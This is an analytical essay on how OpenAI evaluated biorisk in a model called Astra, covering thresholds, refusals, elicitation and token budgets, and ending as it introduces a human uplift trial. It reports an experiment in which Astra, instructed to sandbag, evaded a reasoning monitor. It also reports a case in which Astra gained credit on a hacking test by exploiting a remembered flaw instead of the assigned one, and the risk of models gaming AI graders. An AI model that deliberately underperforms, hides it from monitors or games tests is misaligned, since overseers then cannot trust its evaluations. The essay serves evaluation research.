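In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat its product ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, according to the product's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fourteen months later, OpenAI made a similar precautionary determination for Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, is detailed enough for a reader to follow the reasoning from individual test questions to the determination.

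### Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting

The High threshold in biology concerns people with basic training who want to create a known threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that these people mainly lack practical laboratory skill. They can't work out why an experiment failed, and they lack the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about these skills.

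| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a guess would succeed at most about one time in 15. The tacit-knowledge questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The other two tests ask for short written answers. ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures, each altered to contain a serious error. For TroubleshootingBench,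 scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then devised three questions about each.

When refusals are counted as successes, Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and said that further laboratory trials with people might change this conclusion.

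Astra's three passes out of four are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four tests address the same supposed bottleneck and each additional result therefore adds less information. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated or close to it, and is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would have one pass and one fail. The determination is still reasonable, because OpenAI already had High safeguards in place for earlier models, and one low score on ProtocolQA isn't good enough evidence that Astra was below the threshold to justify removing them.

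### Where the High thresholds come from

OpenAI set three of the four thresholds at the 80th percentile of a group of experts, a score that about a fifth of them beat. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for the virology test averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, these experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. The same post reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on matched questions. o3 had therefore passed this indicative threshold long before Astra.

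The other two groups were smaller, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best three or four. If OpenAI had drawn its 12 at random from all qualified scientists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that none of them belonged to the top fifth of the profession, in which case the threshold would be too low. It could just as easily be too high if the group happened to include several exceptional people.

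For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer, which gave a consensus score of 80%. A group that votes usually does better than its average member, so this is probably a harder standard than the average expert's score. OpenAI seems to score models in a similar way, because its results table for two smaller GPT-6 models labels the metric "cons@32", which normally means the most common answer in 32 attempts. One of those models, GPT-6 Sol, scored 79.2%, about half a question short of the threshold.

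All of these thresholds are based on the idea that a model that can troubleshoot as well as a good expert might be able to stand in for one. But the capability threshold is about novices, and nobody has shown that novices start to benefit when a model outperforms 80% of experts. A model as good as an average virologist might already be a great help to someone who knows no virologists. It's also possible that a model that answers written questions very well would be of little use to a person who can't describe what went wrong.

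The ProtocolQA result also calls for caution. Experts scored higher on its published procedures than on the unpublished ones in TroubleshootingBench, with an 80th percentile of 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra scored higher on the unpublished ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the two groups of experts may have differed, or ProtocolQA's answer key may reject some reasonable answers. Astra's low score on ProtocolQA isn't statistically decisive either. If its adjusted score represents 49 correct answers out of 108, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55% and just includes the threshold.

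### How refusals change the result

OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore uses automated probes to identify refusals and calculates a second score that counts each one as a success. The ordinary score, which counts refusals as failures, is a lower bound on the model's ability, and the adjusted score is an upper bound.

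Both bounds are above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and both are below it on ProtocolQA, so the way OpenAI treats refusals does not affect those three results. It does determine the result on the tacit-knowledge test, where the 80% threshold lies between the bounds of 63.3% and 90.0%.

The percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so 16 refusals or incomplete answers account for the gap. Astra needed 48 to reach the threshold, so it would have passed with correct answers to at least 10 of those 16 questions. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have passed comfortably. But the questions a model refuses are probably not typical of the test. They are likely to be the most sensitive and could also be the hardest.

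SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out of its scores, which avoids assuming that the model would have got them all right or all wrong. But this can still bias the scores. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, only two models beat it on certain biology tests once refusals were excluded, and both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. They may have been more capable, or the questions they answered may have been easier.

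Even the adjusted score is not clearly above the threshold. For 54 correct answers out of 60, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) runs from about 80% to 95%, which puts the threshold at its lower edge. This interval accounts only for chance in which 60 questions were on the test, and it assumes that Astra knew the answers to all 16 questions it didn't fully answer. If those 16 answers are counted as wrong, the score is 38 out of 60 and the interval runs from about 51% to 74%, entirely below the threshold. The treatment of refusals therefore matters more here than the small number of questions.

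The test leaves open whether Astra knows more than an expert panel. Reporting a pass as a finding that it does would exaggerate the result, while reporting 63.3% as a fail would give false reassurance. OpenAI's use of the upper bound makes sense as a way of deciding who bears the burden of proof.

The adjustment for refusals will become less useful as refusal training improves. A model that refused every question would have a lower bound of 0% and an upper bound of 100%, whatever it knew. The gap between the bounds on the tacit-knowledge test has already grown from 19 points for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, to 27 for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.4's scores as 65% and 83.8%. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

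Refusals can also change without a change in the underlying model. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of Astra's successor rarely refused requests in one sensitive test when OpenAI's external filters were off. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. An ordinary score would have fallen sharply from the first variant to the second.

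The obvious solution is to give the same 60 questions to a helpful-only model. OpenAI used such a model in its Critical-level tests and gave one to SecureBio, but it reports no helpful-only scores for the four High-level tests. A helpful-only score might have settled whether Astra was above the indicative threshold for tacit knowledge.

### When every recent model passes

OpenAI had begun to doubt the tacit-knowledge test in July. Of the three new models in the GPT-5.6 results, Terra had the highest adjusted score, 84.1%, even though it is cheaper than the flagship, Sol. All three scored below the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggested that the test was saturated and that the differences were noise. This is plausible, since Terra's score and Astra's 90% differ by only about three and a half questions.

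Scores on TroubleshootingBench have also stalled, although Astra's ordinary score is only 48.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% in July, less than GPT-5.5. A test can stop distinguishing between models well short of a perfect score if the remaining questions are ambiguous, have faulty answer keys or tend to produce refusals. The scores have stalled above the indicative threshold, so the result for the High level is unaffected. But OpenAI can no longer tell how far above the threshold a new model is, and so whether it is getting closer to the next one.

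OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October for a life-sciences model, still lists TroubleshootingBench in its table of contents. The tacit-knowledge test is not listed there under its old name.

### The four Critical-level tests

OpenAI chose to test biological design for the Critical level. This level covers a model that helps experts develop new threats or completes the whole engineering cycle itself. In each task, a model predicts the results of real experiments that are harmless or low-risk.

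| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package (AAV) | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.529 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function (SHP2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How readily certain coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

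The four scores are on different scales. The AAV score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The SHP2 score measures how much of the variation in the laboratory results the model's predictions explain. The coronavirus score combines several measures of prediction and ranking. The fourth score is a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to a mutation that then occurs. If this penalty is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as such penalties usually are, helpful-only Astra gave the actual mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to meet the threshold.

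Astra crossed none of these thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. Because refusals might hide ability, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only model on the three new tests and compared the result closer to the threshold with that threshold. This result came from the helpful-only model on the coronavirus and evolution tests and from the ordinary model on SHP2, so removing refusals didn't always raise the score. Helpful-only training may have side effects, or the difference may be chance, but it is sensible to test both models either way.

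The thresholds are much less secure than those for the High level, where OpenAI could measure how well experts did. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the evolution test it also used a statistical baseline. It wrote that setting a threshold for each of these tests "is difficult" and called its approach preliminary. It doesn't report how much the 14 experts disagreed. If half of them would have put the SHP2 threshold at 0.45 and the other half at 0.75, an average of 0.60 would hide that Astra's score was close to what some of them considered dangerous. The AAV threshold of 0.600 is older and comes from what OpenAI calls internal and external expert guidance.

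### What 0.528 against 0.600 establishes

Of the tests on which Astra missed the threshold, it came closest on the AAV test, which the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics developed. The model receives 5,000 examples with their measured results and must rank 1,100 others. A simple baseline that uses ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288, so Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from this baseline to the threshold.

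The miss is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,100 sequences, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.57 around Astra's score, which excludes the threshold of 0.600. Related sequences would make the true interval somewhat wider. So the result establishes that Astra, with the tools and instructions it had, ranked these variants less accurately than the threshold requires.

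It is harder to say what this implies about danger, because models that differ greatly in other respects have almost identical scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, Astra 0.528 and the later, cheaper GPT-6 Sol 0.534. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of prediction. But random error in laboratory measurements limits how well any prediction can match them, and all of these models may have reached that limit. If the limit is below 0.600, no model could ever cross the threshold, however capable, and the test would offer only false reassurance.

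OpenAI could check whether the threshold is attainable with the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. If a specialist design tool scored 0.65 on the same data, the model's miss would be stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. Repeat measurements of the same variants would also show how much of the disagreement is experimental error. The card reports neither a positive control nor repeat measurements.

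Scores on the other tests are further from their thresholds, which makes the overall conclusion more secure, but they raise a similar puzzle. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.463 on the coronavirus test, slightly above either version of Astra, and both versions of Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the evolution test. Either progress in general ability has helped little with these tasks, or the scores reflect how each model happened to approach them. If the second is true, the tests are less useful as warnings, because a model with a better approach might suddenly score much higher.

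A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing in this experiment suggests that Astra held back in the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, so low scores alone are weaker evidence of low ability than they were for earlier models.

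The most important limitation of the four tests is that they all measure novel design, which is only one of five bottlenecks OpenAI identified on the way to the Critical level, with the help of a workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The others are creative ideas, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. A model that was poor at the tests' predictions might still meet the second part of the threshold by running the whole engineering cycle with existing design software. The four misses are fairly good evidence that Astra isn't an exceptional biological designer, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the threshold.

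OpenAI has started to fill these gaps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two exploratory tests. One tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology and grades how novel they are. The other tests how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests that assess the High and Critical levels from those that are only informational, which makes it easier to see which scores could have affected a determination.

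### Leaked formats, remembered answers and faulty graders

Two older Critical-level tests show how much can go wrong in interpreting a score. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct every time, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. OpenAI set the threshold at 30% on the advice of 20 experts, reasoning that errors compound over a long project and that a step with a low success rate can hold back every later step.

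When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out the format from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". A model that knows one of five answers is right can guess it 20% of the time, which is two-thirds of the threshold score. It would then need only modest real skill to reach the threshold, and OpenAI might have mistaken the effect of a leaked format for a dangerous ability.

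The final version of Astra and a helpful-only model both scored 0.0%. These scores are suspiciously low, since random single guesses would have done far better. Astra most likely chose several proteins or none on most questions. If so, its score reflects how it understood the instructions more than what it knows about proteins, and the zero is hardly reassuring. OpenAI has retired the test.

In the other retired test, models designed DNA sequences, which were then compared with the output of a free design tool. Astra won 11.27% of the comparisons, far below the threshold of 90%. The problem with this test was that another AI model judged the sequences by predicting how well each would work, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. As models improve, they could raise their scores by learning to exploit the judging model's mistakes. OpenAI decided to invest in tests that use real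 experimental data instead.

Unpublished data also protects against contamination, which occurs when a test's answers were in the model's training data. All three new Critical-level tests rely on it. Turner describes a small exploratory test that does too, in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. But outsiders can't check the questions, and such data is scarce.

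The clearest example of contamination comes from ExploitBench, a hacking test on which Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A model gets five attempts at each of 41 flaws, with partial credit for progress and full credit if any attempt achieves a full break-in. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory and used that to break in. It still received full credit. In another test, ExploitGym, an AI judge prevents this by checking that the model used the intended flaw.

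On the new set of flaws that OpenAI built in response, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 100% on the original set, and GPT-6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 81.7%. Memorization can't explain the whole drop, because the new figures count only complete break-ins while the old ones include partial credit. The new flaws may also be harder. Even so, reading the perfect score as mastery of this kind of attack would clearly have been an exaggeration.

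The lower score was still not reassuring, because OpenAI found that Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an attack. The percentage doesn't reflect this.

A faulty grader can also make a model look weaker than it is. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. OpenAI found that the public grading program often couldn't trace a model's result back to the right part of the code, which capped the scores. OpenAI added an AI agent that audits the model's work, and reported the problem to the test's maintainers. With the improved grader, Astra scored 85.4%. A hidden cap is dangerous if it lies below a threshold, and it can also make a test look saturated when models are still improving. The new grader may make mistakes too, and an AI judge that is too generous would push scores up.

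### What an outside tester found

SecureBio tested Astra before release with OpenAI's external filters switched off, and had access to a helpful-only version. On the virology questions it didn't refuse, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen and between OpenAI's lower and upper bounds of 55.8% and 63.1%. All three figures are far above 31%, so this is the most trustworthy of the four High-level results. The two organisations' results aren't fully independent, because both used SecureBio's questions, but Astra scored almost the same, 57.7%, on a newer version of the test.

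Astra did not improve on two other tests. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* explains that SecureBio developed several non-public benchmarks to measure abilities beyond textbook knowledge that matter for real misuse. On the one about human pathogens, Astra scored 65.9%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5%. On World-Class Bio, which tests rare expert knowledge, it scored 61.6%, down from Sol's 67.6%. Taken alone, the virology record and the World-Class Bio score would lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra knew more biology than its predecessor.

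SecureBio found clearer progress in longer tasks, where the model works on its own with software tools. In one, the model reproduces biological AI systems from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. But in July, OpenAI had reported 85% for helpful-only Sol on this benchmark. Comparing the two reports would suggest a slight decline, even though Astra scored much higher than Sol in the like-for-like comparison. The tasks or the method must have changed between the reports.

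This weakens one of the main arguments for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that they are the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare numerically over time and between companies. That is true when the test stays the same, but OpenAI's virology set shrank from 350 questions to 322 between July and September, and its description of the AAV test changed from a computer with a graphics processor to one without. The second change may only be a correction to the text, since Sol's score is identical in both reports. Still, a difference of a few points between two reports is weak evidence of a change in ability unless the developer has rerun the older model under the new conditions.

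Two of SecureBio's findings bear on the Critical level, and they are less reassuring than OpenAI's four misses. The two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the limits of its task. On a test of whether a model can get around the safety screening of DNA orders, the helpful-only version produced the first response to receive full marks on both criteria, though SecureBio's expert reviewers doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice. The average score on that test rose only from 0.726 to 0.728, so readers who saw only the average would have missed the most worrying result.

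These findings show that Astra was improving at design in ways that OpenAI's prediction tests, on which its scores stayed flat, did not detect. They don't show that Astra was over the Critical threshold, since designing a workable protein is a long way from designing a dangerous organism. In November, SecureBio found mixed results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, rather than "a distinct step change". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept both GPT-6.2 models at High in biology.

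## How much effort testers put into bringing out a capability

Astra's score of 0.528 on the AAV test depends on the instructions, tools and computing time that OpenAI gave the model. If someone else can get better results from the same model, a score below the threshold is falsely reassuring, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to bring out what a model can do, is the main technical cause of false reassurance.

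In the best-known example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking test rose from 5% to 71% in 2024 when Google's Project Naptime retested it with a better scaffold, the software that passes a model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. The test, CyberSecEval 2, measured how many buffer overflows the model could exploit. These are flaws that let a program write data past the space reserved for it. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model exploited all of the flaws when it could try several times. A developer with an indicative threshold of 50% would have cleared the model after the first test and added safeguards after the second, although the model had not changed.

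### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual ways to raise a model's score without retraining it. Testers can prompt the model to plan or divide up the task, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise one another. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. One commenter inferred a sixfold gap between Anthropic's early-warning tests and its red line, so better elicitation alone could use up a buffer of that size.

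A safety buffer only has to cover the capability that testers fail to bring out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked techniques as simple as asking the model to reason step by step, according to a comment on *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online review of company practice. The company believed the resulting gap was small.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on research tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One was a simple loop that let the model act, see the result and act again, while the other two made the model plan first. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold, but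 Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds on these tasks than the other two Anthropic models did.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the difference. That matters for choosing a scaffold, but the lesson for a threshold decision is the same, because the score changed a lot while the model stayed the same.

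More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It measured the length of software task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. When METR resampled its data to test the comparison, Claude Code came out ahead with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, which is no better than chance, and Codex came out ahead with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Both products are designed for a person to check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there. Testers can't tell in advance which scaffold suits a model, so they have to try several and report the best result.

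### Extra training

Fine-tuning can supply skills that prompting doesn't bring out. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic examples of hacking exercises. Its single-attempt success rate on a benchmark of such exercises rose from 2.0% to 7.7%, while giving the original model a second attempt raised its score only to 3.0%. The trained model was still weak, but a tester who relied on prompts alone would have underestimated what the model could do with training by almost a factor of four.

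Whether testers need to fine-tune a model depends on who might get hold of it. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, as can anyone if the developer publishes them, but a customer who can only send it messages can't.

The developer's own training can also make a result out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had solved before. A test that found no dangerous capability in the earlier version would not have covered the later one, even though both had the same name.

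### How success grows with budget

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because each one costs money. A low cap can hide an ability almost completely. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives a harmless example from engineering. A model limited to 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 construction tasks, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it completed 32 of 62.

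AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens on hacking tasks than testers typically allow. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

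AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the model would cross an indicative threshold of 20% at about 14 million tokens. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million would measure the model as well below the threshold, even though an attacker with seven times that budget could get it over. The attacker could easily afford this, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

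Tight token budgets first cut off the longest tasks, which are often the most relevant to a threshold. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for one of AISI's simulated attacks, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task AISI described in its earlier report takes 12 hours.

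The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI kept the lower cap in its long-running measurements so that it could compare old and new models, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. That makes the low cap unsuitable for ruling out a capability, though it is reasonable for tracking progress.

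Outside hacking, the results are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other tests.

| Test | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
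| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Budget still matters on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, although the gains there were small, because testers already allow millions of tokens. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens had raised performance on these two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, performance had levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where it gets no useful feedback.

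Other researchers have found limits to the gains from larger token budgets, even in software and security. METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 to 32 million tokens, and the model's result barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget improved scores on a test of attack skills but helped little on a test of defence, where models often kept searching after missing the key clue. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance eventually levelled off in every period of model releases it examined.

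The only reliable way to check whether a budget was too small is to raise it and see whether the score rises too. Counting how often the model ran out is not enough. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget made almost no difference. The engineering model also kept running out, but doubling its budget changed the result greatly. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound, and the developer should describe it as one.

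### What would count as enough effort

No general test can show that elicitation is complete, so the most useful practical standard for developers is whether testers did at least as much as a realistic attacker could. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation if the threat is an unsophisticated attacker. For more capable attackers, they want testers to use the best known methods, including fine-tuning, and to watch public leaderboards for new ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends matching the effort to the attacker's resources and testing models that rarely refuse requests. It also points out that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths, which a test of either model alone would miss.

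AISI suggests choosing a budget using cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each run costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest point shows what a thrifty attacker would spend. It is a poor upper limit because a state intent on breaking into a particular system would be willing to pay more.

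Testers also need to know why the model failed. Guidelines from METR (2024) separate failures with an easy, general fix from real limitations. A refusal, a crash or a prompt that cuts off the instructions doesn't show that the model lacks an ability, so testers should correct the problem. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, they should try to improve its performance on separate practice tasks, but still count any failure that remains in the final test. Using separate tasks keeps them from tailoring their methods to the final test. METR described these guidelines as reasoned guesses that it had not yet fully tried out.

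Independent reviewers can then read the transcripts and check whether the testers explained each failure correctly. METR also suggests asking a second team to try to beat the first team's score. This is a stronger check than reviewing paperwork, because a large improvement shows that the first team missed something. A lack of improvement is reassuring only if the second team was skilled and had enough time and money.

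Checking a model's scores against the trend across earlier models takes less work and can warn testers that they have underestimated a capability. If a new model scores well below what its predecessors and its training compute suggest, testers should suspect their methods before concluding that progress has stopped. Astra's flat scores on OpenAI's biological design tests warrant this suspicion. A score below the trend doesn't prove that the methods were at fault, since a model may really be no better at a particular skill.

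Testers can also try their methods on a model they know has the ability, like the positive controls Kaur recommends. *The Elicitation Game* tested methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but a technique that alters a model's internal activity did not. Such tests measure how well a method works on an ability that researchers hid on purpose, which may be easier or harder to find than a hidden ability that arises in ordinary training. A model may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform, so failing to find an ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

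Even thorough testers need a margin for methods that people discover after release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for these improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Neither approach sets the size of the margin, but testers can estimate it roughly from their own recent progress. If their last round of work raised the score by ten points, a model five points below the threshold is not safely below it.

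### When many attempts exaggerate an ability

More effort can also make a model look better than it is. AlphaCode, a programming model from Google DeepMind, solved almost no problems in one attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million, according to research quoted by METR (2026). These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is fair if a program can quickly check each answer and discard the bad ones. Without such a check, common ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stop improving after several hundred attempts, according to the same review.

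Suppose a model succeeds at a step 10% of the time. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count only the best, it will succeed about 65% of the time. Now suppose an attack has five such steps and the attacker gets only one chance at each. The chance of completing the attack is one in 100,000, but someone who mistook 65% for the model's reliability at each step would put it at about 12%.

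McFadyen and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can matter. On HealthBench, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above a fixed mark. The models succeeded 50.1% of the time with one long run, and 78.4% of the time when the researchers split the same budget among ten shorter runs and counted the best. But a patient given ten different answers may not know which to trust. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the score by less than three points.

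In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues also credited a model with its best submission, out of as many as 999, even when it had no way of knowing which was right. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when the testers told it whether each answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues regard such feedback as most realistic where a checker already exists, as it does for computer code. Someone with a hard scientific question rarely has the correct answer to check against.

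Some corrections meant to prevent false reassurance can also introduce this error. METR's guidelines allow testers to count a run as a success if it failed for an easily fixable reason. Testers who do this assume that the model would otherwise have finished the task, just as OpenAI assumes in its adjusted biology scores that Astra knew every answer it refused to give. It is better to fix the problem and rerun the task.

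The right measure of success depends on the threat. Counting the best of many attempts, as ExploitBench does, makes sense for a hacker who can discard failures in private, but the success rate of a single attempt matters more if a failure would alert the defenders. A developer worried about a model operating unsupervised for long periods needs to know how consistently it performs. AISI's report that Mythos Preview completed the harder simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts is useful for all of these purposes. It shows that the model can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

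The choice is harder in biology because it depends on the user as well as the model. An expert might recognise the one good answer among ten, while a novice might follow a bad one and waste weeks in the laboratory. Testers have to watch people use the model to find out how often that happens.

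## Trials with people: does the model help a novice do the work?

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives people with basic training meaningful help. The most direct way to test this is to give the model to some novices, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. A benchmark leaves out most of what a novice has to do. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, worked out which details matter and described them in the right terms. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that alone, then judge whether the model's answer is right and carry it out by hand.

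In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. The group without the model shows what people can do with the internet alone. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend calculating an uplift ratio, which is the success rate of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people with the model succeeded five times as often. They also want testers to run the model alone on the same tasks, to show how much of its ability people fail to use. Like benchmarks, trials have to use proxy tasks.

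### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

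All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before they were assigned to groups. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that resemble parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

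Four people with models achieved this, and five without.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Uplift ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
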